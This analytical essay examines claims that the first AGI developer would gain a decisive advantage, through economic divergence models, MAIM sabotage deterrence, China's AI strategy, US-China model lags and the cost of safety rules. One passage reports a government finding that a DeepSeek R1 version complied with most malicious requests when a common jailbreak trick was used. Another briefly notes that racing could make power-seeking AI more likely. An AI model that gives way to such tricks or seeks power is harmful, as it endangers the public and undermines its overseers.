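The attack has to work almost perfectly the first time. If a defence stops 99 percent of 500 warheads, five get through. Designing a better defence may be quick, but a country also has to build it, test it and fit it into its existing forces, while its rival watches and adds weapons or hides those it has. Nobody has a good estimate of how long this would take with superhuman engineers, but it would probably take longer than the weeks or months by which AI developers usually lead one another, because much of the work is physical.

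The United States once had something close to a decisive advantage and did not use it. In the late 1940s it was the only country with atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and Pimpale recounts that some senior officers favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. The idea never got beyond a planning exercise. President Eisenhower later objected to such a war, saying "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." A less scrupulous government might choose differently, and a safer weapon might be more tempting, particularly if threatening to use it were enough.

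### Economic growth that compounds

The remaining route is economic. The leader's economy grows so much faster than everyone else's that rivals can no longer compete, even though the leader never attacks them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models when this would happen.

The model compares a leader and a follower on how good their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Better AI encourages wider deployment, which provides experience that improves the AI and extra income that pays for more hardware. But imitation and the spread of knowledge reduce the lead over time.

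In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds immediately. Call the rate at which a technology lead fades a, and the rate at which a deployment lead fades b. Let ρ be the strength with which a technology lead adds to the deployment lead, and β the strength of the effect in the other direction. A technology lead of 1 can then sustain a deployment lead of ρ/b, the level at which gains and losses balance. A deployment lead of that size can sustain a technology lead of βρ/(ab). If this is more than 1, the two leads feed each other and keep growing. The condition for divergence is therefore

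β × ρ > a × b

If both leads fade at 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, but the gap widens indefinitely if both are 0.3, even though neither lead could last by itself.

When hardware is scarce, the condition becomes

β × μ > a × (c − μ)

where c is the rate at which a hardware lead fades and μ measures how strongly higher income adds to it. Suppose a and c are both 0.2. If μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6 for the gap to widen. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma associates with spending about 10 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure, β has to exceed only 0.2. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader if the leader is rich enough to buy its way out first.

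Recursive self-improvement makes these conditions easy to meet. If a technology lead grows by itself instead of fading, the countries diverge regardless of what happens with deployment.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about 21 percent of them, the two sides tended back towards parity. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap was widening, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the two sides converged, but it had more effect on the size of the gap. When investment adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of simulations with at least a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent.

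These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology lead grows or fades from a uniform distribution between −0.30 and 0.50, so in about five in eight simulations, leads were self-reinforcing by assumption. Those simulations produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The results show that recursive self-improvement would be a powerful cause of economic dominance, but not how likely it is. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

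Even with self-reinforcing technology, the leader took an average of about 10 years to become 100 times richer than the follower. Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its technology and investment. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 6 percent of cases when technology leads were self-reinforcing, compared with 68 percent when they were not. Followers did better when they acted earlier.

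By Sytsma's figures, a leader 100 times richer than its rival could spend as much on hardware in one year as the rival's whole economy produces in ten. Sytsma cautions that even this advantage doesn't imply an ability to coerce anyone. The United States has not managed to disarm North Korea, even though the American economy is already hundreds of times the size of North Korea's.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* goes further in rejecting the idea of a finish line. It describes AI competition as a marathon to spread the technology through the economy, in which the first country to build AGI won't necessarily benefit most.

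### Anthropic's prediction for 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Anthropic presented a version of this assumption to investors while seeking $300 million, according to AIwire (2023), which cites documents obtained by TechCrunch. In its pitch deck, the company wrote that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

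At the end of 2026, none of the three leading companies is so far ahead that the others have stopped competing, and several American and Chinese developers are still trying to join them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. R1 surprised senior American officials and many leading developers, according to Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

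Anthropic was predicting what would happen after 2026, so it could still prove right. It also wrote of "companies" in the plural. If "anyone" meant new entrants, the prediction looks better, because a startup would now struggle to match the three leaders. But having three leaders is very different from having one winner that can disable the rest. It is also a poor reason to rush, since each leader has close rivals whether or not it spends another month testing its next model.

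The deck was a sales document, and investors like to hear that a market will soon close to newcomers. Still, its prediction should make people more sceptical of similar claims about the next two or three years. Recursive self-improvement could make the next round different from earlier ones, but anyone who claims this needs evidence about that process and can't rely on the general tendency of leaders to pull ahead.

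### Rivals might not wait

The main strategic objection to the assumption is that all four routes take time, during which the leader's competitors can act. If the first AGI could disable everyone else, every other nuclear power would have a strong reason to stop the leader from finishing it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on this reasoning. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It goes as follows:

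1. A country begins a bid for AI dominance, most recognisably by starting a recursion.
2. Its rivals find out, through espionage or by watching its data centres.
3. They conclude that they are in danger whatever happens. If the country keeps control of its AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone.
4. They sabotage the project. They might start by secretly degrading its training runs, then attack its computers openly, and finally bomb its data centres.
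5. Because the country expects all this, it doesn't make the bid, or it accepts limits and inspections.

To make this situation more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that countries discuss in advance which projects would provoke sabotage, agree on ways to verify what data centres are doing, and build those data centres far from cities.

Critics doubt almost every step. Arnold concentrates on detection. Intelligence agencies can see chips and data centres but not a new algorithm, and the US failure to anticipate R1 suggests that they could miss an important advance. They could also raise a false alarm. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Both governments would be watching many laboratories at once, each with reasons to hide its progress. It would also be hard to distinguish spying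 to monitor a project from spying to steal it.

It would also be hard for a country to decide when to strike. A nuclear launch is a single unmistakable event, whereas AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would treat as the threshold for an attack. A country that waits for certainty may act too late, and one that fears its rival will strike first has a reason to strike even earlier. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country which reached superintelligence before being hit could prevent the attack altogether. He and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

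It is also unclear whether anyone could contain the sabotage once it began. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might fail to stop the project and still start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence also requires the important decision-makers to believe in MAIM beforehand, and there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word." They add that a country competing for years under threat of sabotage would want AI that strongly favours its own side and polices its rivals, and that building such AI could make power-seeking behaviour more likely.

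Another objection is that the threatened punishment is too mild. A country that gives up its project loses roughly as much as it would in a successful attack, so it may as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are mostly describing the dangers of a race to superintelligence, which would exist without MAIM. They argue that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make countries nervous anyway, and that their proposals are meant to give frightened governments something to do short of war. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage comes before the rival has its weapon and so works even if nobody knows who did it. They say there would be time to act, since most projections have a recursion lasting months to years. They accept that a threat may not stop a determined country, but expect it to make the country divert money from research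 to protecting its data centres.

The reply is persuasive about the source of the danger but less so about whether the proposals would contain it, because they depend on governments interpreting each other correctly in the conditions that make this hardest.

MAIM doesn't have to keep the peace to weaken the argument for racing. A plan to win quickly and then disable the competition works only if rivals fail to notice, fail to act or fail to do enough damage. Any of these could happen. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might gain a decisive advantage because China didn't understand what was happening in time. But counting on that would risk nuclear war if China did understand. Politicians also make such a misunderstanding less likely when they announce that the winner of the AI race will take everything.

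### Preparing to come second

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that makes it less important who reaches AGI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* starts from the danger that belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage will drive an all-out race. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

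Mazarr's essay proposes a related approach in more detail. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would protect itself by dispersing and hardening its computing infrastructure, improving its cybersecurity and preparing its society to function through disruptions. The approach is modeled on Cold War submarines, which made a first strike pointless because they could survive it.

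This conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja would see it as a sign of hostile intentions if a rival hardened its projects and refused inspections. The disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would bring military power. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years between some discoveries and their practical use, so no single moment offers "absolute hegemony". If he is right, resilience gives each side time to adapt. But if one side could get far ahead in a few months, hardened data centres would protect its bid for dominance from the only people able to stop it.

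Even in that case, resilience, unlike threats, raises the value of coming second, and in the models of the previous section a country that can accept second place has less reason to cut corners. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management are a way to compete, since a country that loses the initial sprint could still pull ahead later.

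### Which versions survive

The assumption is weakest in the form that would justify the most haste, which is that a developer a few months ahead could use AGI to disable every competitor, including nuclear-armed states, before they respond. For this to happen, the AGI would have to improve itself quickly without being stolen, the attack would have to be nearly perfect, a government would have to be willing to carry it out, and rivals would have to do nothing in the meantime. None of these is impossible, and a large enough gap in superintelligence might make several of them easier at once. But they would all have to happen within a short period, and there is little evidence for most of them.

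A slower version of this scenario is more plausible. If AI research becomes self-reinforcing and its benefits stay mostly with the leader, a modest lead could grow into economic dominance over about a decade. That is a good reason for a country not to fall far behind, but a much weaker reason to skip a few weeks of testing, because such a short delay matters little in a contest lasting years. The delay could matter more if it came just as AI research became self-reinforcing, but an untested model would also be most dangerous then.

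The most modest version of the assumption, that the first developer would gain customers, income and perhaps a temporary military edge, is very likely true. Companies have always competed for advantages like these. Coming second would not be a catastrophe, so the advantages of coming first can't justify accepting a serious risk of catastrophe.

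## Whether China is racing, how far ahead the United States is, and what safety would cost

American officials who cite China as a reason to move quickly assume that Beijing is trying to build AGI first and that safety measures would use up too much of the American lead. Much evidence bears on both assumptions, though some comes from people with a stake in the answer.

### What China's government has said and done

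American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan was about AI in general, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds little about AGI in later Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through Chinese industry, partly to boost the economy and partly to cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely useful technology more than a machine that changes history.

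The Chinese government's conduct also suggests that it isn't racing to build AGI. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so a state determined to reach AGI first would probably pool them, yet the government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's AI chips under central control. This is better evidence than the wording of its plans, which could be meant to mislead. But it isn't conclusive, since Washington hasn't pooled American companies' chips either, even though the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

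Several researchers conclude the idea of a race to AGI is largely a Western projection. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years. Kyle Chan says Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the usual story of a race "powerful, yet misleading".

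Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it's dangerous because it could come true. If each government believes the other is racing, both will start. But Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent of his work. American companies have often found the race story useful, as a later section describes, but that doesn't show it is false.

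### What Chinese developers want

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious about AGI than their government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they are pursuing it, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. But Chinese companies have far less money to spend on AGI. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body to interact with the physical world.

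The companies are building large general models anyway. In October 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It also beat models from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

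A country can therefore have companies that are trying to build AGI even if its government isn't racing. The United States was in that position when Altman and Musk founded OpenAI. The distinction matters for policy because a company short of chips can't do what a mobilised state could, and because Beijing could still decide to restrain its companies or back them much more heavily.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes Beijing's approach as "fast follow". By his account, Chinese officials expect to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production. In the meantime they accept models one or two years behind, and hope to gain more from them by putting them into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Alexander infers that most of these officials don't believe in superintelligence, because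 otherwise a gap of that size would terrify them. His account relies mostly on private conversations, but it fits the published plans.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Others think this picture is too reassuring. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that powerful AI has so much economic and military value that the United States and China would by default "race to build it as fast as they can". *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that both countries regard AI as decisive for gaining a military, technological and economic advantage.

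Anthropic makes the case at greatest length in *2028* (May 2026), which concedes that "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. The company argues that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented frontier AI developers, and that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors. China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. On this view, it hardly matters whether a five-year plan mentions AGI. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks, the Communist Party would have had it before anyone else.

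The paper then describes two possible versions of 2028:

- In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China can't match an American advance made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.
- In the other, Washington has left the gaps in its controls open or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese industry and the military adopt them faster, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services around the world.

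Anthropic expects safety to suffer in the closer contest and says Chinese developers already take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

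Anthropic's scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict. The scenarios also make the present look better than it is. Anthropic describes a US lead of only a few months by 2028 as a failure, but outside testers measure roughly that lead today.

On the public evidence, the Chinese government isn't racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, since a wish to reach AGI first doesn't seem to drive its decisions. It does want to lead in AI, and some Chinese companies want AGI. Beijing could change its mind. Its new five-year plan came out a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. After the announcement, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

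### Computing power and money

The largest American advantage is in chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang (2026) estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. Alexander estimated ten times in 2025. The difference probably comes from how each estimate was made, since Wang also says the gap is still widening.

More dramatic figures usually measure something else. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. This compares two manufacturers' output, but Chinese developers also use American chips they stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad, so they have much more computing power than Huawei can supply. Anthropic's other figure, an elevenfold American advantage, is a projection of what would happen if Washington tightened its restrictions.

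American companies also have more money. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's latest AI Index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, and counts 50 notable American models against 30 Chinese ones. China is ahead in electricity. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. He used to think this would help China win in the long run, but he now thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones, and extra electricity is of limited use to data centres without chips.

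### Why the lag in months depends on the measure

The gap between the models themselves is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the leading ones are Chinese. Raschka counts the days between the first time a public, closed model reached a given score and the day an open-weight model that scored as well became available to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available on 4 November and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Anthropic says that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. The comparison excludes such models, so China's best may be closer than Raschka's figure suggests.

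Other estimates for 2026 come from CAISI (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and from a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, July | About 1.5 months |
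| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days on 4 November, 93 days on 3 December |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, July | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests, April | About 8 months |
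| scaling01 | Time for China to match Mythos Preview (forecast) | About 11 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Kimi K3, for example, appears twice with very different results. More than half of the weight in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. The Epoch index assumes that each model has a single underlying level of ability, and that tests differ in difficulty and in how well they separate models of similar ability. It then finds the values for all three that best explain all the scores together, so a good result on an easy test counts for less. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

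A model can also be close overall but far behind at something important. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that British and American government testers in July scored Kimi K3 at 32.2 percent for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. But the gap in hacking seems to be narrowing. AISI found that leading open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on such tasks through most of 2025, compared with the 4 to 7 months in the table.

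The measured lead also depends on the date. Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 to 93 days within a month because no better open model came out, although neither Kimi nor the American model it had matched had changed. The lag will drop again at the next big release. Someone can therefore make the lead look small by quoting the lag on the day of a Chinese launch, or large by waiting.

Most estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as China's best model is now. A government that wants to know how long it will have an ability to itself needs to know how long China will take to match today's best American model, which is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 estimated a lag of 11 months for Mythos Preview from the overall Chinese trend, and between eight and nine months from Moonshot's own trend. These estimates may have been too long.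 By 4 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5, a public model of nearly the same ability, on the index that Raschka uses. Epoch's index might give a later date.

Percentages are even less informative than months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, and the Stanford index gives 2.7 percent. A gap of this size can represent months of work if models are improving slowly on the test. Even a good index doesn't convert neatly into time. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since late 2024, so an 8-point gap should take nearly seven months to cross. Yet Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have been 8 points but only four months behind. Both can be true if the best models recently improved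 much faster than their average rate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that every test belongs to a particular era, so no fixed set can track the gap fairly over several years.

All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get a model of that class until 9 June. If a Chinese company had released an equally good model that day, it would have looked level with Anthropic despite being about three and a half months behind. Chinese developers may also hold back models, but scaling01 suspects that legal uncertainty was delaying the strongest American releases in 2026.

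The American lead in public models is probably between three and nine months. Volz and Metz report that Western experts generally say about six months, and Wang says six to nine. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as chip controls and a crackdown on copying take effect. None of these figures is close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

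### Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost

Alexander's calculation is the best-known attempt to compare the lead with the price of safety. It considers the rules that American politicians were debating in 2025, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would make the largest developers publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the answer is yes. The calculation has five steps:

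1. The United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years.
2. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. OpenAI might have to spend $25 million to do the same work.
3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the bill. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would bring the true cost to about 1 percent.
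4. A later round of rules, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add another 1 percent.
5. If American training costs 2 percent more, the tenfold advantage falls to about 9.8.

If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of 12 to 24 months, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, then a 2 percent increase in cost uses up log₁₀(1.02), or 0.86 percent, of that lead, which is three to six days.

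Alexander's conclusion would hold even if some of his inputs were badly wrong. The rules would use up about 1 percent of the lead with Wang's sevenfold advantage, and about 3 percent with a twofold advantage. Alexander converts the advantage into a lead of one to two years, which looks too long because American and Chinese models are only three to nine months apart, but if the lead is shorter, the time lost to the rules shrinks in proportion. If GPT-6 cost only $2.5 billion to train, the tests would add 1 percent to that bill instead of a tenth of a percent.

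The result depends much more on what the rules require developers to do. These rules take money and staff time to follow, but they don't require anyone to stop. Although the tests are cheap, acting on a bad result might be expensive. If a test shows that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer has to tell the government, but Alexander's 1 percent doesn't include several months spent fixing the problem.

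### Stricter measures

The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how more demanding measures would affect the lead. The table assumes Alexander's tenfold advantage and his lead of 12 to 24 months, and includes two other influences on the lead for comparison.

| Change | Computing advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2 percent to costs | 10 to 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules that add 10 percent | 10 to 9.1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
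| Raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power | 10 to 7.9 | 5 to 11 weeks |
| Rules that double costs | 10 to 5 | 4 to 7 months |
| A six-month halt in development | Unchanged at first | 6 months |
| Chip smuggling at its usual rate | 31 to 10 | 6 to 12 months |
| Selling advanced chips to China | 10 to 2 | 8 to 17 months |

Alexander considers the possibility that each rule costs ten times what he estimates and that there will be ten such rules. If their costs add up, training becomes twice as expensive and the United States loses four to seven months. So he is right that the current proposals are trivial, but enough of them together would not be.

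The third row shows how much lead would be lost by increasing safety research as much as in Gan's model, where the increase removed a little under a third of the risk. Giving up a few weeks of lead for that reduction seems well worth it, even if the true benefit is much smaller.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei imagined an American lead of two years, of which developers could spend six months making sure that their own systems were safe, leaving a lead of 18 months. With the lead that outsiders measure today, a six-month halt would leave three months at best and could put China ahead. Amodei also discussed the objection that China will "jump ahead" if American legislation slows developers down, and called it "absolutely correct". That may well be true of a long halt by the United States alone, but it's wrong about rules that delay developers by a few days.

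Even a six-month delay might shorten a developer's lead by less than six months. A developer that only postpones a release can keep training its next model while it tests the current one, so it loses sales more than technical progress. This is less reassuring if the developer uses the untested model for its own research, since the danger may begin with that internal use.

Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. Arbel and Tokson cite o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If half of China's speed came from following American developers, a six-month halt would shrink the American lead by only about three months. Nobody knows the real share, and it would fall as Chinese companies ran out of published American work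 to learn from.

Gan found that the best common pace for three companies would take 51 months longer than racing, which is longer than any plausible U.S. lead over China. If safety requires a slowdown that long, the United States would need China to slow down too. Most people who call for a pause do ask for an international one.

### Larger ways of losing the lead

The last two rows of the table show how much more depends on chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and later rules closed some of the gaps. Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips,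 the ratio would fall to about two. These ratios describe one year's additions, so the totals would take several years to change as much as the table implies. Even so, the differences between the ratios are far larger than any effect SB 53 could have.

Enforcement of the chip export controls is weak for something so valuable. Alexander writes that the agency responsible for stopping smuggling has about $50 million a year to do it. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from another country. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

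Copying further reduces the US lead. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Arbel and Tokson note that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. How much this helped them is uncertain. It may partly explain why Chinese models are only months behind despite having much less computing power, but catching up is also easier than leading because the leader has already shown which ideas work.

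Outright theft would be worse, because a thief who gets the model file doesn't need to train anything. Arbel and Tokson say that security at American AI companies is often too weak to keep out a skilled foreign government, and that at least one major company has already lost data to an intruder. If a theft erased a three-month lead, it would set the United States back 15 to 30 times as much as Alexander estimates the safety rules would.

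Some of those rules could prevent such losses. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft. A system for verifying chips' locations, which safety advocates want for monitoring a future agreement, would also make smuggling harder. Alexander therefore argues that it's too early to say whether safety rules would shorten the American lead or lengthen it. The rules' direct effect is a delay of a few days, so preventing even one serious theft would more than make up for it.

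Nvidia and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, dispute that chip controls protect the American lead. They have argued that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, while a ban pushes them to build their own. Alexander replies that Beijing is determined to become self-sufficient anyway and would use American chips in the meantime. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but thinks this hardly matters because he expects the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s has much less reason to support the controls, since by then the controls might have helped create a strong Chinese chip industry.

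A longer lead helps safety only if developers spend the extra time on it. In a 2025 example, Amodei set aside a quarter of the lead for making AI safe. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic asks for a lead of up to two years and describes it as breathing room for setting rules and norms, but doesn't say how many of those months developers should give up for safety.

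## How the race with China is used against regulation

American companies warned officials about Chinese AI well before anyone in the United States proposed serious AI safety rules. At first they used the warning to ask for money and to defend themselves against other kinds of regulation. Since 2024 they and their allies have used it against testing requirements, state AI laws and even a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government.

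### Altman's "A.G.I. Manhattan Project"

In the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at later meetings and told one official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in a 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

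*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One of them concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

Altman says he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts "in exactly this way", which does not rule out a similar description. He later published a long statement calling the profile "incendiary" and admitting to many mistakes, but the passages in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* don't mention the 2017 meetings. China did publish its plan to lead the world in AI that year, so Altman may have been exaggerating a real effort, but a public plan for AI in general is very different from a crash programme to build AGI.

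### From Facebook's defence to chip controls

Mark Zuckerberg made the argument publicly in April 2018, when the Senate called him to testify after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. His prepared notes, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer points out that Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square two years earlier, while courting the Chinese government.

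The claim first had a large effect on law through the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and which had many members from the industry. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial developers, and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration then imposed chip controls in October 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

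Palantir, which supplies software to the military, and Scale AI were among the companies that had urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China. In those years, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. But at this stage, fear of China was as likely to produce new rules as to prevent them. The export controls were a form of regulation, and they cost American chipmakers sales.

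### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website against the bill. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. On the site, the firm offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

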